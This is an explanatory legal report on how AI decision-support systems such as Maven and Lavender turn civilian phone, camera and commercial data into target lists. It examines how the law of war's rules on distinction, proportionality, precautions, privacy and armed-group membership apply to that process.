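# AI Target Intelligence, Civilian Data and the Protection of Civilians under the Law of War

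## How data becomes a target, and what the law of war requires

Target intelligence is the information that armed forces use to decide whom or what to attack, and where to find it. Much of it now comes from civilians, who produce it in the course of ordinary life: phone calls, messages, posts, a van's daily route past a camera. No army can read all of that by hand, so software sorts it. Programs that propose, rank or check targets for a person who then makes the decision go by the name of decision-support systems. Their inputs, according to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), include satellite imagery, social media feeds and mobile phone signals. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war.)

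The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), consists of the treaties and customary rules on conduct in armed conflict. According to the foreword to Melzer's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), when states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, armies faced each other across clear front lines and civilians were mostly elsewhere. The rules that shield civilians from attack came later, and they depend on who people are and what they are doing. Software determines these facts, or appears to, by inference from records, whereas a soldier facing a uniformed army could determine most of them by looking.

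The best-documented system of this kind is Maven Smart System, the US Defense Department's main AI targeting platform, built by the data company Palantir. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map, marks possible targets for analysts to validate, and lets a user order the strike from the same screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and that by September a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000.

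### One phone, followed to the end

Yusuf, an invented example, repairs generators in a city where an armed group is fighting the government. He has never fought. His phone contacts the nearest mast at intervals, even when he isn't making a call, and the network records the times and places. The army obtains those records (for example, by intercepting signals or from the phone company), films his district from a drone and copies posts from a neighbourhood chat group. This is incidental civilian data, which Yusuf and his neighbours produced for their own non-military reasons and the army collected.

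At this stage analysts have only a phone number and its trail. To identify the person using the phone, they merge the trail with other records. A subscriber register gives a name, a social media account shows a face and some of the person's friends, and the drone footage shows a van outside an address. Analysts can draw on many sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024, according to CSIS. Each time analysts merge two records, they are guessing that both belong to the same person. If Yusuf's brother-in-law registered the SIM card, the file now has the wrong name, and anything analysts add later may mix up the two men.

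Next, someone chooses the features, meaning the facts about a person that the computer will count. They might include calls to known members of the group, changes of SIM card, and night visits to a building that the army watches. Yusuf matches all three. Members of the group ring him when their generators break down, he buys whichever prepaid card is cheapest, and he visits at night because that is when the power tends to fail. Contacts are a realistic choice of feature. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe machine-learning systems that use a person's contacts to predict links with a terrorist organisation, or even seniority within it.

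A model uses the features to compute a score, say 0.83, by comparing Yusuf with people whom the army has already labelled as members, so the score measures how much he resembles them. Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza, is the best-known system of this type. Its kind of classification is harder to check than the recognition of equipment, because no picture of Yusuf shows whether he belongs to an armed group. In early tests, Maven recognised tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In snowfall, Maven's accuracy was 30%. Those are poor figures from an old version, but an analyst could at least look at the picture and see whether there was a tank in it.

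A score puts someone on a target list only if it reaches a threshold that someone has set. With the same score, Yusuf is on the list at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more fighters but also more repairmen. Setting it is a policy decision, and a commander who is short of targets may well choose differently from one who isn't.

The army then needs a place and time to strike, so it goes back to the phone's data. At eleven at night the phone is in the third-floor flat where Yusuf, his wife and his children sleep, but Yusuf may have lent it to his son and be somewhere else.

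An officer opens the file, which lists a name, a score, an address and perhaps an estimate of how many other people are in the building. Nadibaidze and colleagues list designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving among the stages of targeting. Armed forces can use software in each, so the officer may be judging the combined output of several programs. An officer who relies on that output alone becomes what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp". If the officer approves, an aircraft strikes the flat. If the army then records Yusuf as a dead fighter, his record may become a labelled example for training the next model.

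The ICRC also warns that an error in one system can cascade across a whole planning process. Some invented arithmetic gives the idea. Suppose the army is right 95% of the time about each of four things: whose phone it is, which records belong with it, whether the owner is a fighter, and whether he is where the phone is. If the errors are independent, all four are right in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of cases, and nearly one file in five contains a mistake. (In practice one wrong phone number can spoil all four answers. The mistakes then cluster in fewer files, which are wrong throughout.)

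### Advice and autonomy

Nothing in this story is an autonomous weapon, because an officer approved the strike. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select targets and use force against them with no further human action. Diplomats and scholars have long concentrated on these weapons, but Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the advisory software may have more influence on how armies fight. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common assumption that such tools merely assist. They conclude from reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 that the software is increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which may leave little for the human to decide.

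Human approval matters legally because, as the ICRC stresses, the duties under the law of war fall on people and never on the program. In Yusuf's case, they certainly fall on the officer who gave the approval. It is less clear whether they also fall on the analyst who chose the features or whoever lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, though those people did as much as the officer to put Yusuf on the list.

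### The rules on attack

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct their operations only against military objectives.

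Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few related categories. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat the person as a civilian. So Yusuf is protected by default. He can lose that protection under Article 51(3), which protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

Under Article 52, an object such as a building or vehicle is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about whether a house or school makes such a contribution, the attacker must presume that it does not.

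Article 51(5)(b) sets out the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule assumes that the target is lawful, so an error about the target carries over into the assessment of proportionality. If the army has wrongly identified Yusuf as a fighter, it counts his death as a military advantage instead of civilian harm, and weighs only the expected harm to his family against it. The mistake therefore makes the strike look more proportionate, as well as making Yusuf look like a lawful target.

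Article 57, on precautions, requires the parties to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Of these duties, verification bears most directly on Yusuf's file and on the 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before that strike, according to Just Security.

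### Which rules bind whom

Strictly speaking, Protocol I does not govern Yusuf's war. It applies to international armed conflicts, which are mostly wars between states, and his is a non-international conflict between a state and an organised armed group. A treaty as such also does not bind a state that has not joined it. According to the reference article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025, but the United States and Iran had signed without ratifying and Israel had never signed.

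Customary law fills much of both gaps. Els Debuf, who headed the ICRC's customary law project, described it as rules that come from "a general practice accepted as law", in remarks quoted by the Charity & Security Network. If the practice is widespread and uniform enough, the rule binds even a state that never formally accepted it. Henckaerts's 2005 *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists the rules that the ICRC's study found and the conflicts to which each applies. Most of the Protocol's rules on attacks are listed as applying in both kinds of war.

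| Subject | Protocol I | Customary rule in Henckaerts | Applies in non-international conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Art. 48 | Rules 1 and 7 | Yes |
| Who is a civilian | Art. 50 | Rule 5 | Yes |
| Presumption in case of doubt | Arts. 50(1), 52(3) | No separate rule | – |
| Loss of protection | Art. 51(3) | Rule 6 | Yes |
| Military objectives | Art. 52(2) | Rule 8 | Yes |
| Proportionality | Art. 51(5)(b) | Rule 14 | Yes |
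| Precautions | Art. 57 | Rules 15–21 | Yes, though Rule 21 only "arguably" |

Rule 21 requires attackers to choose, among targets of similar military value, the one that endangers civilians least. The missing presumption is the more serious gap for someone in Yusuf's position, because it is the rule that a score of 0.83 would most clearly have to overcome. Its absence from the list doesn't prove that it isn't customary law, since Henckaerts notes that the study did not try to determine whether every treaty rule is customary.

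### Membership and conduct

A soldier in a regular army is a lawful target because he belongs to it, even when he is asleep or cooking. Medics and chaplains are exempt, as is anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A civilian may be targeted only while taking a direct part in hostilities. In wars between states, membership is usually easy to establish, since national law defines who is a soldier and uniforms show it. It is harder to establish for an armed group inside a state, which keeps no register that its enemy can consult and whose members may farm by day and fight at night.

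Melzer, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, proposed a test for such groups. For the purposes of attack, the group consists only of people with a continuous combat function, a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. They may be attacked for as long as they hold that role. Other people who join in the fighting remain civilians and lose their protection from attack only during each specific act, including preparation for it and travel to and from it. Someone who works for the group without fighting keeps that protection throughout.

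The two grounds require different evidence. Months of phone records might help to show a lasting role, but they are close to useless for a civilian's single act. That ground depends on what the person is doing at the time of the attack, which a score from last week can't show. Yusuf's 0.83 fits neither ground well because it measures how closely his contacts and movements resemble those of members. A generator repairman's can resemble them very closely even if he has no combat role and commits no hostile act.

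Melzer's continuous combat function test is not binding in itself. The ICRC's readings of the law have unusual influence because it is neutral and independent, dates from 1863, and has a mandate from states, through the Geneva Conventions and other instruments, to protect and assist people in armed conflict. It also played a large part in developing the rules. *ICRC Guidance on Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) followed five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each of 40 to 50 legal experts, and describes their discussions as contentious and without consensus. The ICRC published the guidance as its own view and expressly stated that only treaties and custom can produce binding law. A government can therefore reject the test without breaking the law, but it still may not attack people who are civilians under the treaties and custom that bind it.

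These rules still apply when an army uses software, and the ICRC itself thinks that careful use could help commanders spare civilians. The remaining question is whether inference from civilian data still weakens the protections and, if so, which steps between Yusuf's phone and the strike are responsible.

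## Whether the law of war limits the taking of civilian data

The army first took Yusuf's phone records, and it is hard to name a rule against this. One can argue that there is none, because the law permits armies to gather intelligence, and the detailed rules that protect civilians in Additional Protocol I govern attacks, which intelligence gathering is not. On this view, an army may copy, film and store whatever it can get about a civilian population, and the law begins to matter only when someone proposes a strike.

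The law of war has long allowed armies to gather information. Article 24 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, an earlier treaty on land warfare, accepts measures "necessary for obtaining information about the enemy and the country". Armies also need information to comply with Article 57 of Protocol I, which requires them to verify their targets. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* that the experts who reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia read Article 57 as obliging commanders to set up an effective intelligence system. But armies may not gather information by any method they like. They may question prisoners, for example, but may not torture them for answers. Article 24 itself covers only "necessary" measures, so it is open to question whether an army needed to collect a whole city's calls.

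It is also true that copying a record is not an attack. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and there is nothing violent about a second copy of Yusuf's call log. Governments have said the same of much rougher conduct. Roy Schöndorf, setting out Israel's position on cyber operations in 2021, wrote that seizure of property and detention had never counted as attacks. (Laurie Blank and Eric Talbot Jensen quote the passage in Buchan and Lubin's *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict* (2022), a collection of essays by lawyers.)

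So the ban on disproportionate attacks does not cover the collection of data, but other rules might. The argument that the law of war leaves collection unrestricted also needs the premise that no other rule applies to what an army does with civilians' data. The best evidence for that premise is that neither the treaties on the law of war nor the ICRC's study of customary law mentions privacy or data protection, as Privacy International points out in *On the Applicable Legal Frameworks and Regulatory Gaps*. The group regards this gap as a danger. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the Protocol doesn't mention software either, yet nobody concludes that armies may use software as they please.

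### Constant care

The most promising rule is Article 57(1), which requires constant care to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations". The paragraphs after it refer to attacks, so the drafters' choice of a different term here suggests a wider duty, although the article's title, "Precautions in attack", supports a narrower reading. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC interprets "military operations" to include any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Britain's military manual also treats the term as wider than "attack", and requires commanders to consider how their plans will affect the civilian population and to reduce that effect as much as possible. In Buchan and Lubin's volume, Eliza Watt, a lecturer in law at Middlesex University, relies on both documents to argue that the duty covers drone surveillance.

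Lubin's version of the duty is broader, covering anyone who gathers intelligence, or collects or manages data, to advance combat. A contractor or a civilian spy agency would therefore owe the same care as a soldier. He would use a case-by-case "proximity test" to decide how close the link to combat must be. He admits that the test is subjective, and he finds data gathered for another purpose especially difficult. Yusuf's records are an example, because the phone company kept them to run its network and send bills, and owed no duty under Article 57 when it did so. But the army took them to find people to attack, and at that point the link to combat seems close enough on any version of the test.

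Lubin thinks the duty definitely binds states outside the Protocol. He cites the ICRC's study of customary law and the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which found that no state appeared to contest the duty. Michael Schmitt, another specialist whom Lubin quotes, calls it an open question whether Article 57(1) reflects customary law, and finds it uncertain what the article would require in a concrete case. If Schmitt's doubts are right, it is uncertain whether the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, owe this general duty.

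Whether the law of war limits the taking of civilian data depends mainly on what an army must spare civilians from. Lubin and Watt include loss of privacy, and Watt adds the fear caused by constant surveillance. Lubin cites Article 58, on the defender's precautions, which refers to "dangers" and not only to damage, and a UN General Assembly resolution about sparing civilians from the "ravages of war". Neither phrase obviously covers the copying of a text message. Watt concedes that the list of precautions in Article 57(2) suggests the drafters had death, injury and damaged buildings in mind. Another difficulty is that the duty to spare civilians also covers "civilian objects", such as houses, which can be spared from bombing but have no privacy to lose.

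Even if only physical harm counts, the duty of constant care still regulates data, because wrong data gets people killed. Lubin describes "targeting banks", files of possible targets that armed forces prepare before a war, each with a location, a military value and a list of sensitive sites nearby. A building that held weapons when an analyst wrote the entry may since have become a kindergarten. An army that never rechecks the entry has not taken constant care to spare the children. Lubin compares this to European Union data protection law, which requires whoever holds personal data to keep it accurate and up to date. In Yusuf's case, the army would have to find out that his brother-in-law registered the SIM card. It would probably also have to guard its files, because a stolen list of suspected fighters or informers endangers everyone on it.

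The physical reading sets no limit on how much data armies may collect. It may even encourage more collection, since a commander anxious not to hit the wrong flat has a good reason to gather more. A limit requires the broader reading, under which Watt would have commanders weigh the need to identify targets against civilians' privacy, and restrict surveillance by area, duration and amount of data. Watt calls this a "progressive interpretation", and Lubin describes the duty as a "temporary gap filler". These are proposals about how armies ought to read the rule. Article 57(1) has some bearing on collection even on the narrowest reading that takes "military operations" seriously, but the claim that it already forbids mass collection goes well beyond the texts.

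### The right to privacy, at home and abroad

In human rights law, Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence, and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects much the same things. The International Court of Justice has held that human rights treaties continue to apply in war, except where a state uses its power to suspend a right (known as derogation). War is an obvious ground for suspending the right to privacy, but Watt found no state that had suspended Article 17 because of an armed conflict. Governments prefer to rely on the exceptions for national security and similar aims, which they can use without notifying anyone.

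Some lawyers reply that the law of war takes precedence over human rights law when both apply, because it is more specific. That argument works well for killing, which the law of war regulates in detail, but less well for the taking of civilian data. The law of war has no privacy rule to replace Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, unless its old permission to gather information is read as settling the question.

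Distance is a bigger obstacle, because a state owes human rights duties mainly to people on its own territory. It owes them abroad when it has effective control of an area or physical control of a person, and some governments deny even that. An army that intercepts calls from across a border controls neither the city nor the caller. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that there is generally no effective control of an area while armies are still fighting over it in a "context of chaos". Russia's full duties began once it had gained control. The right to privacy is therefore weakest where an army is most likely to use data for strikes. Yusuf is better placed than some because the army that took his records belongs to his own government and he lives on its territory. A foreigner under the same surveillance would find it much harder to show that the treaty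 applied at all.

The right to privacy, where it applies, does not rule out mass collection either. UN human rights bodies tend to regard the bulk collection of communications as disproportionate in itself. The European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient, and in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) it accepted bulk interception if there are adequate safeguards and oversight. That case concerned peacetime programmes, and a government at war would ask for fewer restrictions.

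Leah West, a former Canadian army officer who now teaches law, writes about facial recognition in Buchan and Lubin's volume. She argues that a state's privacy duties depend on its control over the area and the level of violence. At the height of the fighting the duties are minimal, and the army should concentrate on the intelligence it needs to avoid hitting civilians. As control grows and violence falls, the same programme becomes harder to justify, and the army must cut it back. Even in the worst phase, according to the Lieber Institute's *Privacy vs. Precaution in Future Armed Conflict*, a commander's need for information cannot override the privacy rights of an entire population. West's scheme is sensible but demanding, because armies must give up a working database when keeping it has become easy. She therefore wants them to settle, before they deploy the system, who may see the data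 and what happens to it after the war.

### An occupier's duties, and the calls on Microsoft's servers

An occupying power controls the territory it occupies, so it can't cite distance as a reason not to protect the civilians there. Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention entitles civilians in its hands to respect for their persons, their honour and their family rights. The ICRC's early commentary connects "honour" with the protection of personal secrets, and the ICRC now directs lawyers asking about digital privacy, surveillance and facial recognition to its updated commentary on the same article. But Article 27 also allows whatever measures of control and security are "necessary as a result of the war". Omar Yousef Shehabi, a legal officer at the United Nations writing in a personal capacity, notes in Buchan and Lubin's volume that the accepted examples include making people carry identity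 cards. Databases and cameras that check identity automatically are a small extension of that measure.

The courts have settled little on this question, as Shehabi's account of a phone app shows. In 2019 the Israeli military body that handles civilian affairs in the occupied Palestinian territory launched al-Munasiq, an app Palestinians could use to check their permits. The app had access to users' contacts, photos, chats and location, and its terms allowed the military to use the data "for any purpose". When the pandemic closed the permit offices in March 2020, workers had no other way to check their permits. An Israeli human rights group petitioned the High Court, the military narrowed the terms, and in May 2020 the court dismissed the petition as premature and theoretical. By then more than 50,000 people had downloaded the app. It is unclear what happened to the data it had already gathered.

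The largest reported collection came to light on 6 August 2025, when the *Guardian*, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence corps, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The *Guardian*'s text, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, describes a system in operation since 2022 that took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and Israeli military intelligence. Three sources from Unit 8200 said the archive had helped to prepare deadly airstrikes. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, the archive reportedly held about 8,000 terabytes, and the unit's unofficial motto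 was "a million calls an hour".

The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that it had asked a law firm, Covington & Burling, to review the allegations, and said its standard terms prohibited the alleged use. Reuters (2025) reported that Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services on 25 September. Brad Smith, the company's president, said the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. According to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, the company had examined only its own business records, not the ministry's content. Microsoft maintains that its chief executive did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store. Amnesty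 International noted that the company continued to supply the ministry with other products.

Microsoft's evidence therefore supports the claim that the calls were stored, but the alleged use in airstrikes still rests on the journalists' sources. Storing a million calls an hour is difficult to describe as a measure aimed at any particular threat, and in the West Bank that ought to count against it under Article 27. (Lawyers disagree about whether Israel remained an occupying power in Gaza after it withdrew in 2005.) However, the storage was interrupted under Microsoft's terms of service, not the law of war. Those terms bind a customer only while it uses Microsoft's products, and they offer nothing to the people on the recordings.

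### Copying is not destroying

Lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether data is an "object". The dispute concerns operations that delete or alter data, not surveillance. If data is an object, a country's tax records are a civilian object, and hackers who wipe them break the rule of distinction. If it isn't, that rule does not protect the records. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data too intangible to be an object. A minority would protect at least the civilian data essential to the population's well-being. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 12*, an exercise for lawyers on the same question, also deals with corrupting and deleting datasets.

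It is also disputed whether data is property. In its 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, the ICRC concludes that data is property under the ban on needless destruction by an occupier. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* calls that view reasonable but premature, because the ICRC cites little state practice for it. However, the ICRC regards it as unsettled whether copying data from someone's device could be pillage, because the owner still has the data.

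Yusuf would gain little from winning either debate. Even if data were property, an army could seize it when the necessities of war imperatively demanded it. Blank and Jensen expect that phrase to cover large amounts of data, including information about population movements and data that identifies individuals. In a war between states, an army may also keep enemy public property as war booty.

Press reports in 2026 described hacked traffic cameras in Tehran as a source of target intelligence. Copying the video destroys nothing, since the cameras still work and the footage stays in place. Treating the footage as property would help the hacker, because it would presumably belong to the city or the state, and on Blank and Jensen's analysis the enemy may take it. A driver in Tehran could not easily invoke the right to privacy against a foreign state that controls neither the street nor the car.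 That leaves the duty of constant care, which on the physical reading would require the army to make sure that it had followed the right car. The broader reading would also require it to ask why it was keeping records of everyone else's movements.

An army that buys its data avoids the question of seizure. In November 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to Locate X, a tool that shows the movements of phones using location data from ordinary apps. The command confirmed the purchase, saying that it used the tool for missions overseas and followed procedures to protect Americans' privacy. That assurance did not protect the people it was looking for. Motherboard also traced data from Muslim Pro, a prayer app, to a broker that sold to defence contractors. The app's makers denied selling users' data to the US military and cut their ties with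 the broker. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged to a senator's office that it also obtained commercial location data from smartphones.

An army may buy phone location data with the seller's consent, but the person who carried the phone agreed, at most, to an app's terms. Carrying a phone that reports its position also does not make someone a participant in the fighting. Lubin's reading of the duty of constant care would apply to bought data as much as to an intercepted call, because it depends on what the data is for. Under most of the other rules, an army is in a better legal position if it buys the data than if it hacks a system to get it, though the result for the phone's owner is the same.

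### What collection does when no strike follows

Surveillance can do harm that does not appear in casualty counts. Watt collects findings from Pakistan, where US drones stayed overhead for long periods. People there reported severe fear and stress, and the drones' presence affected schooling, trust between neighbours and willingness to attend funerals. These findings don't isolate the effect of being watched, because the drones could also fire missiles. That effect is somewhat easier to isolate in the occupied Palestinian territory. Shehabi argues that cameras, checkpoints and phone spyware there discourage movement and help the authorities recruit informers, leaving people more isolated and suspicious of one another. In 2014 a group of reservists in Israel's Unit 8200 published a letter refusing further service on missions relating to the West Bank, because of mass surveillance of civilians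 who had no part in hostilities. As Waters (2019) recounts in *An International Right to Privacy*, the reservists faced abuse and threats of prosecution, and nothing seems to have changed.

Covert collection doesn't frighten people who don't know about it, but it can still harm them. If an army secretly buys a person's location history and her file wrongly marks her as a threat, she may face closer monitoring, restrictions on movement or detention, as Just Security warns, even if no one ever proposes to attack her.

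The same records can also protect people. If the army counts forty phones in Yusuf's building at eleven at night, it has reason to expect many civilians there. If the count falls to three the next evening, most of them may have left. Just Security suggests judging targeting software partly by how well it identifies the presence of civilians and the patterns of their daily life. A commander who refused on principle to look at such data would lose a way to spare civilians. The count needs careful handling, because small children have no phones, batteries run out and networks fail in wartime, so a building where the army counts three phones may still hold thirty people.

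This kind of count doesn't require names, messages or records of who visited whom. An army can count the phones in a building and delete the numbers the same night. To put Yusuf on a target list, however, it has to keep his number, track it for months and link it to other files. Protecting civilians is therefore a good reason to collect some data about a whole district, but it hardly justifies building a permanent file on everyone who lives there.

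## Who counts as a civilian, and how sure an attacker must be

Suppose the army keeps its file on Yusuf anyway. The evidence the file must contain before he becomes a lawful target depends on whom the law treats as a civilian and how much doubt an attacker may have about a particular person. Lawyers disagree about both, but someone has to take a position on each before a program can produce a list of targets.

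### Wars between states

For Melzer, a civilian in an international armed conflict is anyone who is neither a member of a party's armed forces nor part of a *levée en masse* (inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader). The armed forces include army cooks and clerks, as well as irregular militias that fight on a state's behalf and with its agreement.

The 2026 Iran war raised some borderline cases. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on targeting in that war counts the regular army, the Revolutionary Guards and those Basij militia units that support military operations as armed forces. Police officers remain civilians unless domestic law, command arrangements or joint operations have made them part of the armed forces. Politicians also remain civilians unless they have operational command. A list of targets reportedly included the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad-Bagher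 Ghalibaf, and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. According to the *Expert Q&A*, an attack on either would be unlawful without clear information that he was taking a direct part in hostilities. Ordering a particular attack would count as direct participation, but approving the military budget would not.

### Wars with armed groups

The treaties don't define a civilian for a war like Yusuf's. In 1975 the drafters of Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on non-international conflicts, agreed to define a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and organised armed groups. They later dropped the definition, along with most of the other rules on the conduct of hostilities, in a last-minute effort to simplify the text. Everyone accepts that government soldiers are not civilians, but there is disagreement about whether members of an armed group are civilians and who counts as a member.

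Israel's High Court classed such fighters as civilians in a 2006 judgment that treated the conflict with Palestinian groups as international. It held that someone who has made a terrorist organisation his "home", and who commits a chain of hostile acts for it, loses his protection for the whole chain, including the periods of rest between acts. Melzer objects to classing such fighters as civilians because one side's entire army would then consist of civilians.

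His own solution excludes fighters from the civilian population but defines them narrowly. He separates the non-state party, which may have political and humanitarian wings, from its armed wing, which includes only people with a continuous combat function. People whose continuous role is to prepare, command or carry out attacks qualify. So does a recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight, even before his first attack. People who only recruit or train others, raise money or write propaganda do not qualify, and neither do those who buy, make or maintain weapons and other equipment outside specific operations. Yusuf would therefore remain a civilian under this test even if he repaired the group's generators full time.

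The United States defines the group more broadly. Its Law of War Manual, the Defense Department's official guide, allows attacks on anyone who is formally or functionally part of an armed group engaged in hostilities, and a support role can be enough. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's criteria with the manual's approach. According to Just Security, lawyers widely accept that members of armed groups can be targeted on the same basis as soldiers. They disagree over whether this applies to all members or only those with a continuous combat function.

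The wider view rests mainly on equal treatment. On this view, if the group may attack the government's cook in his sleep, the government may attack the group's cook too. Melzer himself relies on equality to explain why a group's fighters do not regain protection between attacks. If they did, he argues, they would have an advantage over soldiers, whom the enemy can attack at any time. It is fair to ask why the same reasoning does not apply to cooks. The weapons maker is an even harder case for Melzer, since on his reading a man who makes rockets for the group all year is a civilian unless he makes them for a specific operation.

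Melzer answers that the group's cook resembles the contractors and civilian employees who accompany a state's army and remain civilians. He also rejects, on practical grounds, "abstract affiliation, family ties" and other criteria that invite error or abuse, because a person's connection with an armed group may come from choice, forced recruitment or clan. This is a serious objection to Yusuf's file, which consists almost entirely of affiliations.

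Bosch (2014), in *The International Humanitarian Law Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, reviews complaints by some military lawyers that the ICRC's guidance is too restrictive, and by other critics that it allows attacks on people who pose no immediate threat. The wider view of who may be attacked is easiest to defend when the group resembles an army, with ranks, barracks and a payroll. When it doesn't, an attacker can easily end up counting fighters' relatives as members.

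The practical difference is smaller than the argument suggests, as five people who might appear in one army's files show.

| Person | ICRC's test | Any member of the armed wing |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Target for as long as he holds the role | Target for as long as he is a member |
| Cook for a fighting unit | Civilian | Target, if he belongs to the armed wing |
| Payroll clerk | Civilian | Target, if he belongs to the armed wing |
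| Police officer who only keeps order | Civilian | Civilian, unless the police are part of the armed wing |
| Civil servant who issues birth certificates | Civilian | Civilian |

Any of the civilians in the table could lawfully be targeted while taking a direct part in hostilities. The disagreement is over the cook and the clerk, and the choice of test also affects whether a strike on someone else is proportionate. If an aircraft bombs the tent where the cook is feeding twenty fighters, the commander must count the cook's expected death as civilian harm under the ICRC's test, but not under the wider view.

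The police officer and the civil servant are protected from direct attack under either test, but only if the people applying the wider test limit it to the armed wing, which can be difficult. Schmitt (2020), in *International humanitarian law and the targeting of non-state intelligence personnel and objects*, discusses "mixed groups", which have both fighting and non-fighting organisations. He would treat the fighting wings and the bodies that support them as one armed group, much as a state's various units make up its armed forces. Some intelligence organisations have military and non-military departments, so he considers whether part of one organisation can lie outside the armed group. A civil servant in territory that the group governs works for the group in the everyday sense, so anyone recording his status must take care to show that he does not belong to it in the legal sense.

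### Labels

The person who labels the training data decides how much care to take. Suppose the army captures a laptop containing the group's payroll of 5,000 people. Of these, 3,000 are fighters, 500 are cooks, drivers and clerks in the armed wing, and 1,500 are teachers and ministry staff. One analyst applies the ICRC's test and labels only the fighters as members. Another takes the wider view and labels all 3,500 people in the armed wing. A third is in a hurry and labels everyone on the payroll.

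If the army trains the same program on each set of labels, using the same phone records, it will get three different lists. Suppose each version reproduces its analyst's labels perfectly. Of the people the third version marks as members, 30% are still civilians on any view that lawyers seriously defend, and 40% are civilians on the ICRC's test, which also counts the cooks, drivers and clerks as civilians. The second version's list is lawful in the US government's view, but about one in seven people on it is a civilian on the ICRC's test.

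Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. If the army checks the third version against names it held back from the same payroll, the results will look excellent. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 won't help, since a teacher may score 0.99 for resembling people on the payroll. The officer who opens the file sees only the word "member" and a number. If he works for an ally that follows the ICRC's test, he may approve a strike on a cook without knowing that someone chose a different test of membership for the system.

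The broad label is also easier to apply, because an analyst can take it from a payroll. To label only fighters, an analyst needs evidence of what each person does. Melzer mentions uniforms, distinctive signs, certain weapons and repeated participation in hostilities. A label based on an old payroll also can't show whether a fighter has since left the group. Under Melzer's test, a fighter who leaves regains his protection without having to announce his departure. A lasting physical separation from the group and a return to civilian life are enough.

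### The rule on doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Protocol I, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Melzer applies the same presumption to doubt whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, and thinks it applies even more strongly to doubt whether someone has joined an armed group. Membership exposes a person to attack at any time, so a mistake about it is especially dangerous.

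The parallel presumption for objects, in Article 52(3), is narrower because it covers only objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. It covers Yusuf's flat but would not cover a disused radar station.

Some states attached conditions when they accepted the rule on persons. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. In 2001, France made a similar statement about the safety of troops. These conditions matter much more to a patrol that sees a man running towards it than to an officer choosing whether to bomb a sleeping repairman, since delaying the bombing would not endanger the officer's soldiers.

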